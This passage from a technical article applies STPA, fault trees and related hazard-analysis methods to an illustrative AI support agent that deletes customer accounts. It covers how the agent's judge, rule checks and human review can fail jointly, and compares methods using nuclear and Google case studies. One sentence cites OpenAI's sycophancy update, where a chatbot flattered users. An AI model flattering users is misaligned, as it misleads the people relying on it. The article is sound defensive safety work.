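The reply therefore implies that a fault tree is mainly a way to combine known events and calculate with them, and that the events must come from somewhere else. It also limits what can be claimed for STPA. The blog Entropic Thoughts observes that almost all such problems are obvious once someone explains them, and that the hard part is directing attention to them. STPA can only direct attention too, though to commands and information instead of broken parts. Experiments that compare the methods would have to test whether this finds more hazards.

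### STPA's four steps on the support agent

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat, for example, is a controller that switches a boiler on and off. Switching is its control action, the temperature reading is its feedback, and its process model is its internal estimate of the room's temperature. If the reading is too low, the thermostat will overheat the room even though it is working correctly.

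The first step is to name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the support agent, one loss is that customers lose data they wanted, and another is that the company keeps personal data it should have erased. The hazards are:

- H1: the pipeline executes an unauthorised deletion.
- H2: an account still exists more than 30 days after its owner validly asked for its deletion (an illustrative limit).

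The fault trees covered only H1, so a pipeline that never deleted anything would have looked perfectly safe.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The table below lists the main controllers. The release step is the code that sends approved deletions to the deletion tool.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
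|---|---|---|
| Customer | Request or withdraw a deletion | The agent's replies |
| Language model | Propose a deletion | The current conversation and the account record |
| Rule check, judge and reviewer | Approve or reject; the judge can also escalate | The proposal, and a copy of the conversation for the judge and reviewer |
| Release step | Execute or cancel a deletion | Verdicts, and receipts from the deletion tool |
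| On-call engineer | Pause all deletions; change settings | The monitor's alerts |

The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. There are four ways in which this can happen. For "execute deletion", they give:

| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U1: the release step does not execute a valid request within 30 days | H2 |
| Given | U2: it executes a deletion that the owner has withdrawn | H1 |
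| Wrong time or order | U3: it executes a deletion before the owner has received the copy of the data they asked for first | H1 |
| Wrong duration | U4: it stops halfway, so that the login is gone but the personal data remains | H2 |
| Wrong duration | U5: it continues past the named account and deletes linked ones | H1 |

Reversing an unsafe control action gives a safety requirement. Reversing U2 gives "the release step must not execute a deletion that the owner has withdrawn". Nothing in the pipeline's design so far enforces this requirement.

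The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could occur. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, sort these scenarios into four kinds, which the team can apply to U2:

| Source of the problem | Scenario for U2 |
|---|---|
| The controller behaves wrongly | The release step receives the withdrawal but ignores it because the case already has approval |
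| Feedback is wrong or missing | The withdrawal never reaches the release step |
| The command does not arrive | The release step cancels the deletion, but the network drops the message |
| The controlled process behaves wrongly | The deletion tool receives the cancellation and deletes the account anyway |

In the second scenario, no component fails. On Friday a customer writes, "Close my account, I can't find my invoices anywhere." The language model proposes the deletion. The rule check passes it, since the customer has signed in, owns the account and is under no legal hold. The judge returns "doubtful", because the customer may really want the invoices, and the pipeline sends the reviewer a copy of the conversation. On Saturday the customer starts a new conversation to say, "Found them, so I'm staying." The router correctly sends this to the general workflow. The language model has no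 command for withdrawing a deletion, so it thanks the customer. On Monday the reviewer reads Friday's conversation, finds an explicit request and approves it, as the guidelines require. The release step has all the approvals it needs and deletes the account. The monitor counts an ordinary number of deletions.

None of the fault trees' cut sets occurred. The proposal was authorised when the language model made it, and no safeguard missed anything it was supposed to catch. The hazard arose because the customer changed their mind while the proposal was waiting for review, and the design had no way to pass their new message to the release step. Fault injection would not have found this hazard either, because it can occur without any component failing. The team could fix the design by having the release step check for newer messages from the customer, or by asking the customer to confirm just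 before the deletion.

### Contexts bring the combinations back

The command "execute deletion" is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others, so the analyst has to decide which contexts to consider. Thomas made this part of STPA systematic. He describes each hazardous control action by the controller (S), whether it provides or withholds the action (T), the action itself (CA), and the context (C). A context assigns one value to each variable in the hazard definitions.

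His example is a train's door controller. For the command "open doors", the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. Each variable has two values, so there are eight contexts.

The support agent's release step has at least five relevant variables, and each could take three values:

- What the owner wants: deletion now, deletion later, or no deletion.
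- Legal hold: none, on part of the account, or on all of it.
- Co-owners: none, all agree, or at least one objects.
- The copy of the data: finished or not requested, in progress, or failed.
- Time since the request: under 20 days, 20 to 30 days, or over 30 days.

They form 3⁵ = 243 contexts. The team has to consider both providing and withholding the action in each one, which makes 486 checks for a single control action. Thomas also considers whether providing the action too early or too late would be hazardous, which adds 486 more.

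Fortunately, the team can merge many contexts. Opening the doors of a moving train is hazardous whatever the values of the other two variables, so Thomas marks those as "doesn't matter", and one row replaces four contexts. Four rows then cover all eight. For the release step, five rows cover all 243:

| Owner wants | Legal hold | Co-owners | Copy of data | Contexts | Is executing hazardous? | Is withholding hazardous? |
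|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion later, or none | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 162 | Yes | No |
| Deletion now | Part or all | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 54 | Yes | No |
| Deletion now | None | One objects | Doesn't matter | 9 | Yes | No |
| Deletion now | None | None, or all agree | In progress or failed | 12 | Yes | After 30 days (4 contexts) |
| Deletion now | None | None, or all agree | Finished or not requested | 6 | No | After 30 days (2 contexts) |

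The order of the questions matters because the first question settles two thirds of the contexts if it is about what the owner wants, but none if it is about the time since the request.

The fourth row contains a conflict. After 30 days, if the copy of the data has failed, deleting the account destroys data the owner wanted to receive first, and keeping it breaks the time limit. Thomas gives a general test for such conflicts. Let P(c) mean that providing the action in context c causes a hazard, N(c) that withholding it does, and R(c) that the controller must provide it. A safe rule has to satisfy

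P(c) ⇒ ¬R(c) and N(c) ⇒ R(c)

If P(c) and N(c) are both true, no rule can satisfy both conditions, and the team has to change the design. Here, the new design could alert an engineer on day 20 if the copy has not finished. Thomas raises a similar question about a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors and keeping them shut could both injure passengers. One solution is to let people escape into the next car.

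A team can also rule out contexts that cannot occur. If the company does not offer shared accounts, the co-owner variable has only one possible value, and 81 contexts remain. The team should record why it excluded the other 162, because they become possible if the company later launches shared accounts.

*XSTAMPP 2.0*, by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, describes a software tool that generates the context tables and translates the resulting requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. People still have to decide which contexts are hazardous. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise, because engineers only have to delete the harmless control actions from the generated list. The list is complete only for the variables and values they started with. If nobody thinks of co-owners, for example, it contains no context in which a co-owner objects.

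The most important variable in the table, what the owner wants, is also the hardest to observe. A train has sensors for speed and position, but the support agent has to infer the owner's wishes from text. The table shows that the release step must not act when the owner wants to keep the account, but it does not help the judge recognise those cases.

### STPA applied to AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three systems that use machine learning. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering different parts of its development and use.

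| System | Examples of losses | Example of an unsafe control action or hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in preterm infants | Death or injury of an infant; the doctor's credibility | The data team selects input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis |
| A Canadian reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes | Death or injury; comfort and autonomy | The pump does not release the necessary insulin in time |
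| Text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards | Creativity; diversity; reputation | Developers choose a poor threshold for a safety filter, which lets harmful images through |

The sepsis example shows how a review of the model alone can miss a hazard. The warning is meant to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis. If the model learns from signs that doctors already suspect it, the model could score well on past data and still warn too late to be useful. This could happen even when the model and the accuracy test are both working correctly.

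Other scenarios involved people who lacked information. The developers of an image model often use a dataset that another group collected earlier, and they have no way to report problems back to that group. In the storyboarding case, a responsible-AI analyst set safety requirements for the data, but the diagram showed no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst. By contrast, an insulin pump releasing too little insulin is an ordinary component failure that an FMEA would probably include.

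Rismani and colleagues argue that reviews of separate components overlook these interactions, but they did not run such a review on the same three systems for comparison. They also had more detailed information on some systems than others. For the sepsis model, they relied mainly on a published paper and one preliminary meeting with a developer, while the storyboarding case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. None of the systems was an agent that could take a wide range of actions on its own.

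Researchers who applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI found that it needed few changes. They had difficulty deciding where to draw the boundary around a model, because developers control its architecture and training data but not what it learns. STPA also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits poorly when people make decisions together. The wider range of losses that STPA considers is useful for products such as chatbots. For example, OpenAI's sycophancy update involved no loss of the kind that aircraft engineers usually list.

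### Google's trial on service reliability

Google has used STPA on its internal software since about 2021. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage from that year involving a system that adjusts quotas, the limits on how much computing capacity each service may use. If a service regularly used less than its quota, the software reduced the quota. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and correctly calculated a new quota from that wrong figure. It then waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could object, but it did not notify anyone, and the reduction eventually caused a major outage.

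Google's engineers had paid more attention to the algorithm that set quotas than to the usage figures it received. The delay also failed as a safeguard because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Both problems concern feedback, which Google has often found in its analyses to be less well understood than commands. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say that anyone analysed the quota system before the outage, so the case illustrates the method but does not show that it would have predicted the outage.

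A smaller trial gives better evidence because it took place before Google had built the system. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein, a reliability engineer for Google Maps, describes a design for showing closed roads. The software would read a file of closures, compare it with the previous version, and add any new closures to the map's database. Colleagues had reviewed and approved the design. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found three gaps. They continued and found seven design flaws in about 27 hours of work across five engineers. That total included fixing the flaws, which only meant rewriting the design document.

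One design flaw could have sent drivers into a parade. Suppose version 2 of the file contains a new closure, but writing it to the database fails. Version 3 also contains the closure, so the software finds no difference between the two versions and never retries the write. The design works only if the previous file matches the map, and after a failed write it doesn't. Comparing each new file with the database itself would remove the flaw.

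This scenario includes a failed write, although Google promotes STPA as a way to find accidents in which every part works. The write failure is ordinary, but it exposes a latent design flaw. Fault injection could also have found that flaw once the software existed. STPA's advantage here was finding it before anyone had written the code.

The trial had no comparison group, and another 27 hours of ordinary design review might have found some of the same flaws. Klein is also an enthusiastic advocate of STPA. Google has not published outage counts from before and after it adopted the method. Google's wider claims, that it found hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, come from its own staff.

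### Cost and dependence on the diagram

Google rarely finishes an analysis. Klein's group examined only about 20% of the control structure for road closures, and he says this is typical because the team has usually found so much by then. Stopping early saves work but leaves the rest of the structure unexamined. Engineers would sensibly start with the part that worries them most, so the seven flaws found there are not grounds to expect another 28 in the remaining 80%.

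Training takes more effort than the figure of 27 hours suggests. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control structures. Participants found it very hard to choose the right level of detail. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. The instructors struggled too, because the seven people in the first class each modelled a different software system. When Google offered a three-day workshop on the whole STPA method, only about half of those registered attended, and most participants did not go on to try it on their own systems. Google still relies on experts to help with analyses.

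The result also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. If the support agent's team puts the reviewer and the release step in one box, it is less likely to ask what information passes between them. If the diagram omits the customer after the request arrives, the team may never consider the withdrawal scenario. An omission in the diagram has the same effect as a missing row in an FMEA worksheet. To guard against omissions, the analyst can ask what information the controller would need to avoid each hazard, then check whether the diagram includes that feedback. For H1, the release step needs information about what the owner wants at the moment of deletion, but the diagram shows that it receives only the earlier verdicts.

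### Putting unsafe control actions into a fault tree

STPA does not produce probabilities, which Thomas considers an advantage. He argues that a requirement is either flawed or not, so any probability between 0 and 1 only expresses ignorance. If engineers know about the flaw, they should fix it instead of estimating how likely it is.

That is good advice when the fix is cheap. But a team whose analysis finds a hundred scenarios must still decide which to fix first. Google Maps engineers rank scenarios by the number of ways each can occur and, more importantly, by the cost of preventing it. The number of ways can mislead, because one common route can cause more harm than ten rare ones. In the support agent's fault tree, for instance, the one cut set that included test mode accounted for 83% of the risk.

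Analysts can also add the unsafe control actions to a fault tree. Williams and Clark demonstrate this in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, using a small laboratory cooling system with a pump, a valve and a tank. The hazard is that the tank drains. In an ordinary tree, the valve can fail open because of a mechanical fault. In the extended tree, it can also be open because a controller sends "open" when it should not, or does not send "close" when it should. Analysts then extract the cut sets as usual.

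The original tree had seven basic events and the extended one had 30. It produced 176 cut sets:

| What the cut set contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 12 |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 68 |
| Unsafe control actions only | 96 |

(The paper's text gives 120 for the last group, but only 96 fits the total.) In 18 of the sets, all the unsafe control actions came from one device, either the operators' computer or a network switch. The ordinary tree had suggested that draining the tank took two separate failures, but a single digital device could cause both. The tree also showed that the fan's controller played no part in this hazard, so analysts could leave it out.

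Williams and Clark gave every unsafe control action a probability of 1, only to sort the cut sets. The support agent's team can also estimate how often the withdrawal scenario happens. Let V mean that a valid request goes to human review, W that the customer withdraws it while it waits, and N that the withdrawal does not reach the release step. The new cut set is {V, W, N}. N is a design flaw, so its probability is 1 until the team fixes it, which agrees with Thomas. V and W are ordinary events that the team can count. If 2% of valid requests go to review and customers withdraw 1% of those, the pipeline wrongly deletes about 20 accounts for every 100,000 valid requests.

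For comparison, 2 in 1,000 proposals were misreadings, and about 2.1% of those got past the other safeguards, causing about 4 wrong deletions per 100,000 proposals. On these illustrative figures, the scenario in which no component fails would cause about five times as many wrong deletions as the misreadings that the earlier trees covered.

The last step of STPA, developing the scenarios, can take significant effort. *HAZCADS* (Clark and Williams, 2019) therefore describes a procedure for nuclear plants that uses only the first three steps to build the tree and leaves the scenarios to separate methods. Clark and Williams report that the procedure has always found the known root cause when engineers tried it on real plant systems with known problems, though this is the developers' own account. If the support agent's team stopped after the third step, its tree would include "the release step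 executes a withdrawn deletion" without explaining how that could happen. The team would still have to discover that the reviewer was reading Friday's conversation.

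## Judging whether the analysis is complete enough

Fault trees, covering arrays and STPA's context tables can be complete only for the events, factors and variables that the team put into them. If nobody thought of a hazard, nothing in the analysis will indicate that it is missing, so no method can show that the team has found every hazard.

Long testing does not show that the analysis is complete enough either. Charles Brown, who chaired a US committee on digital systems in nuclear plants, recalled that small inconsistencies kept appearing in plant software for months or years after engineers had tested it in detail. He said he had never seen delivered code without errors, though the systems worked.

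### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can instead check how the team searched and what it did with the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed guidance of this kind for its licensing staff, who review companies' hazard analyses of digital safety systems. According to the NRC's *Research Information Letter 1101*, engineers had been doing systematic hazard analysis for over four decades, but there was little information on how to evaluate the results. This checklist adapts its criteria to a pipeline:

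| Item | What the reviewer asks | Example of a gap in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Does the analysis cover everything the safeguards depend on, in every mode of operation? | It covers normal running but not test mode |
| Sources of the failure list | Which methods, people and past incidents did the entries come from, and do they suit this system? | Nobody who works on the review queue took part |
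| Exclusions | Does each one have a reason, and an assumption that someone can check? | "No shared accounts", with nobody responsible for noticing when the company launches them |
| Independence | What shows that the safeguards do not fail together? | The team multiplied two miss rates without measuring joint misses |
| Tests | Which combinations did the team run, on which versions, and did every fault take effect? | The team counted a pair of faults as tested although the request never reached the judge |
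| Unresolved items | Does every open concern have an owner, and every closed one a reason? | The record omits a failure that nobody could reproduce |
| Fixes | Did the team repeat the analysis after adding safeguards? | A keyword filter now replaces late verdicts, and nobody has analysed the filter |

The row on tests adds to what the letter covers, since the NRC treats testing as a separate activity. The letter also leaves out probabilities, because engineering mistakes can spread through a system in ways nobody can yet trace reliably. The support agent's team does use measured rates, so its reviewer needs to know where they came from.

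The NRC also wants a separate team, preferably with a different background, to validate the analysis, because colleagues in one organisation can fall into groupthink.

The letter describes a hazard log for unresolved items. Anyone who suspects a hazard can add it, and the team records the concern before judging whether it is justified. Nobody deletes entries. To close one, someone signs a reason, such as that an existing safeguard controls the hazard.

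Some entries should stay open for a long time. *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (Antonescu and Lai, 2015) describes a test of a research reactor's control system in which one of 10,000 simulated runs failed to produce a shutdown signal. The testers repeated that case about 100 times without reproducing the failure. If the fault appeared at random in 1% of runs of that case, 100 repeats would miss it about 37% of the time.

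A closed entry needs an argument that a reviewer can challenge. The NRC suggests writing down the claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them, and any conditions. Suppose the team closes the entry on withdrawn deletions by claiming that the release step now checks for newer messages. Its evidence is a test in which a customer withdrew a deletion request in a new conversation and kept the account. The reviewer asks what happens if the customer calls instead. If calls are recorded in another database, the claim holds only for written messages, and the team has to reopen the entry.

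The NRC wrote the letter for reactor safety systems and warns that only experience can show whether it works more broadly. An analysis can also satisfy every row of the checklist and still miss a hazard.

### What comparisons of methods have found

The studies that compare hazard analysis methods do not support using STPA alone. The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA identifies all the causes that other techniques identify and more, which would make those techniques unnecessary.

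The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) applied six methods to two real events at nuclear plants. Its team explained the work at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). The methods were fault trees, HAZOP, STPA, purpose graph analysis, design FMEA (which starts from failures of individual parts) and functional FMEA (which starts from the functions the plant has to perform).

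One event involved a steam turbine that drives a pump to inject water into the reactor. When the water level falls, a steam valve opens, and a switch on the valve signals a digital controller to start regulating the turbine. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C*, says that no component failed and that STPA identified the problem in a blind test. One possible cause he lists is a switch set too high, which signals the controller too late. The slides for *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* also describe EPRI's comparison as blind.

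Hiding the answer from the analysts is a good design, but this result is hard to interpret. EPRI had picked the events from records it had already researched, so some of its team knew what had happened. Thomas, who helped develop STPA, was on that team. His slide lists 14 possible causes for one unsafe command, and a long enough list is likely to include the real cause. He gives no results for the other five methods, so the test does not show that they would have missed the real cause.

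EPRI's broader ratings of the methods were judgements, and its team members did not always agree on them. The team thought FMEA and fault trees focused mainly on failures. Design FMEA was the most common method for digital upgrades, but the team rated it poorly for showing how a digital system fits into the whole plant. STPA was still new to the nuclear industry, and purpose graph analysis seemed the furthest from practical use.

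The committee also disagreed about design FMEA. Dennis Bley, a member, had looked through many of these analyses and found nothing especially useful. Myron Hecht, a consultant, replied that a well-done FMEA that turns up nothing interesting reassures the people who depend on the system. That reassurance is justified only for hazards the method could have found. An FMEA of the support agent with no serious entries would give little assurance about withdrawn deletions, which can happen without any part failing.

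Antonescu and Lai report that by November 2014, EPRI had concluded that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. One way is to start from the losses that matter and use them to choose which parts need a detailed FMEA. Ray Torok, EPRI's project manager, guessed that this might reduce a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages.

Teikari (2014) was similarly cautious about STPA in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA for VTT, Finland's technical research centre. In some systems, STPA had found faults that the traditional methods had missed, but Teikari wanted more experience from independent users. The review did not include an experiment with a hidden answer. Its worked examples cannot show which method finds more, because they apply HAZOP and fault trees to Korean reactor protection software but STPA to a steam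 valve in another reactor design.

A controlled experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method on each. The students had two hours of training per method and two hours for each analysis, and did not know the hypotheses. Each group agreed on one list of software safety requirements per system, which made nine lists in all.

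| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but it does not show how much each method missed. The three shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods reported the same requirement or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, three methods that each found every requirement would all score 33%.

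The share of requirement types that each method found is more informative. On average, STPA missed 30% of the types that the three methods found between them, which is evidence against the superset claim, at least for beginners. This result may overstate how well STPA did, since the types come partly from a classification by Leveson. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

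With only three lists per method, one unusually good group could have affected the results considerably. There was also no answer key, so the experiment cannot show what all three methods missed.

Beginners can use STPA to find real flaws. After a series of seminars and workshops, NRC staff used it to find flaws in control-system designs, but this does not show whether they would have found the same flaws with another method.

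For the support agent, the evidence favours using at least two methods with different starting points, such as FMEA and STPA. The team could also test itself as EPRI did, by giving new analysts the design from before the busy afternoon, without telling them what happened, and seeing whether they list a late verdict together with the missing-verdict setting. It should also count everything else they list, because naming the right combination among 20 is better evidence than naming it among 2,000.

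### Estimating missed hazards from two teams

Two teams that analyse the same pipeline separately can compare their lists of hazards to estimate how many neither has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, its 24 hazards imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general,

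estimated total = (first team's count × second team's count) / number shared

Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen.

Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 36 to 45 hazards in total, or up to 9 unseen. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hazard. If a reviewer decides that three of the shared entries describe different hazards, only 15 are shared, and the estimated total becomes 48, with 9 unseen.

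More seriously, the formula assumes that hazards found by one team are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. Suppose there are really 60 hazards, 20 easy and 40 hard. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones, but the first team finds only 30% of the hard ones and the second 15%.

| | Actual number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
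| Hard hazards | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

The counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives an estimate of 40 hazards with 4 unseen, but 24 are actually unseen. The teams worked independently, but they tended to find the same easy hazards. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for separately written programs.

Applying the formula separately to easy and hard hazards would give the right total here. But a real team doesn't know in advance which hazards are hard, and both teams found so few of the hard ones that one more or less would change the estimate enormously. There may also be hazards that neither team could find, for instance because both worked from a diagram that left out the customer's later messages. The number of these hazards can't be calculated from the teams' lists.

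The estimate can also be too high if one team looks mainly at broken parts and the other at commands and feedback, because they may find few of the same hazards. A large estimate of unseen hazards is therefore a reason to keep looking, but a small one is not a good reason to stop.

### Language models as analysts

A language model might seem to be a cheap second team because it can list possible hazards in minutes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help apply a modified form of STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the product, 145 losses these people might suffer, and 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge similar hazards into 50, while a person supervised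 the level of detail.

Some of the suggestions were useful. Hong and colleagues say that without a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. Other entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance, were closer to missing features than to dangerous states.

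The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard. The researchers followed up three of the 50 hazards and then worked through one control action, data scientists changing the model or its prompts, in detail. They still considered developers essential for judging which suggestions were relevant and important.

This was an illustration for a position paper and had no answer key, so it does not show what share of the real hazards GPT-4o found, how many of its suggestions were wrong, or whether a second run would produce the same list. Current models are several generations newer than GPT-4o and may do better.

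The support agent's team can measure these things for the model it plans to use, starting from the 36 hazards its two teams have found. In an illustrative run, the model lists 120 items, and staff match 27 of them, each to a different one of the 36 hazards. They judge another 3 to be real hazards that both teams missed, and the other 90 to be duplicates, irrelevant or wrong.

- Coverage of the known hazards is 27/36, or 75%.
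- The share of items that add nothing is 90/120, also 75%.
- Repeatability is the share of the 30 real hazards that the model lists again in another run with the same instructions.

The three new hazards may matter more than any of these percentages, because a model with 100% coverage and no new hazards would only confirm what the teams already knew. Sorting the 1,159 hazards for the hiking chatbot would also take about 39 hours at two minutes each.

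Two runs of one model are a poor substitute for two teams, because the model may miss the same hazards every time. Suppose each run finds 30 real hazards and 27 are the same. The two runs have found 33 hazards between them, and the formula estimates a total of about 33, even if there are others that the model always misses. Switching to another company's model helps only if it misses different hazards, and language models often share errors. The model should be used to add to the list that people make, but its failure to find anything new should not count as evidence that the list is complete.

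### Which changes reopen the analysis

An analysis applies only to the pipeline as it was on a particular date. The NRC treats any change to a system it has already reviewed as the start of a new review, because a change can invalidate earlier conclusions. That suits reactors, but a team that edits a prompt every week could not restart its analysis each time, so it needs to know which conclusions a change affects.

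| Change | What it can invalidate | What to recheck first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, including a switch the team did not request | Separate and joint miss rates | Combinations that include that model's errors, and whether the language model and the judge now share an underlying model |
| Prompt | Miss rates for the requests it concerns | Requests close to the new wording, such as a partner asking to close an account |
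| Threshold for a "doubtful" verdict | Shares of cases that the judge approves, rejects and escalates | The review queue, expired cases and withdrawn requests |
| Hardware | Response times and numerical results | Late verdicts, and outputs at the batch sizes in use |
| Removed workaround | The assumption that a hidden fault is harmless | The fault tree with the removal included, and a test on a copy of the pipeline |
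| New tool | The boundary, the control diagram and the list of factors | Ways in which each new command could be unsafe, and routes around the existing checks |

A change meant to improve safety can make a different combination of failures worse. Suppose the team lowers the threshold for "doubtful" so that reviewers see more of the judge's mistakes, and the share of valid requests sent to review rises from 2% to 4%. If the withdrawal flaw is still unfixed, the wrong deletions it causes rise from about 20 to about 40 per 100,000 requests. Misreadings cause only about 4 wrong deletions per 100,000 proposals, so catching all of them would not offset the increase.

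To find the affected combinations, the team can follow these steps:

1. In every worksheet row, cut set, exclusion, test and measurement, name the components, settings and versions it relies on.
2. When something changes, search these records for it and for anything that depends on it.
3. Repeat the measurements and tests that the search finds, and reconsider the exclusions.
4. Look for new connections, commands and operating conditions that the old records could not have included.
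5. If the team adds a safeguard as a result, treat it as another change and repeat the steps.

Suppose the team rewords the judge's instructions. In the tree for deletions that break a fixed rule, {A, R, J} and {A, R, E, Q} both depend on the judge's verdicts, so the team needs to measure the judge's approvals and escalations again. It should also check whether extra escalations are slowing the reviewers down. But the probability of {A, C} doesn't change, because test mode ignores the judge's verdict. This set accounted for 83% of the calculated risk, so most of that estimate remains valid.

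The covering array needs only a few new tests too. Suppose a new model version adds a value to one of the twelve factors in the earlier test plan. The other eleven factors have three values each, so the new value forms 33 pairs with them. Three tests can cover all 33 if each test uses a different value of every other factor. To cover every three-way combination that includes the new version, the team can rerun the 15-test array with the model version fixed at the new value. As before, faults that stop a request early need extra tests.

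This kind of search finds only dependencies that someone has recorded, so the team still needs quality checks on the live pipeline. For example, when Anthropic changed its load balancing in 2025, no record could have linked the change to a routing error that nobody had yet identified.

Some changes also happen without the company making them. A provider may switch the model, a new group of customers may phrase requests differently, or reviewers may fall behind during a holiday. The team should therefore monitor the conditions its analysis assumed, including the model version that answered each request, the share of hard cases and the age of the oldest case in the review queue. When one of these moves outside the range the team analysed, the team should run the same search as it would for a planned change.

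Many small updates can also make the dependencies harder to understand, even if the team checks each one properly. The team can periodically, for example once a year, ask people who did not work on the original analysis to redo it from the current design without seeing the old list. Comparing the two lists gives a new estimate of how many hazards remain unfound, and any hazard that appears only on the new list reveals an error in the routine updates or an oversight by the first team.
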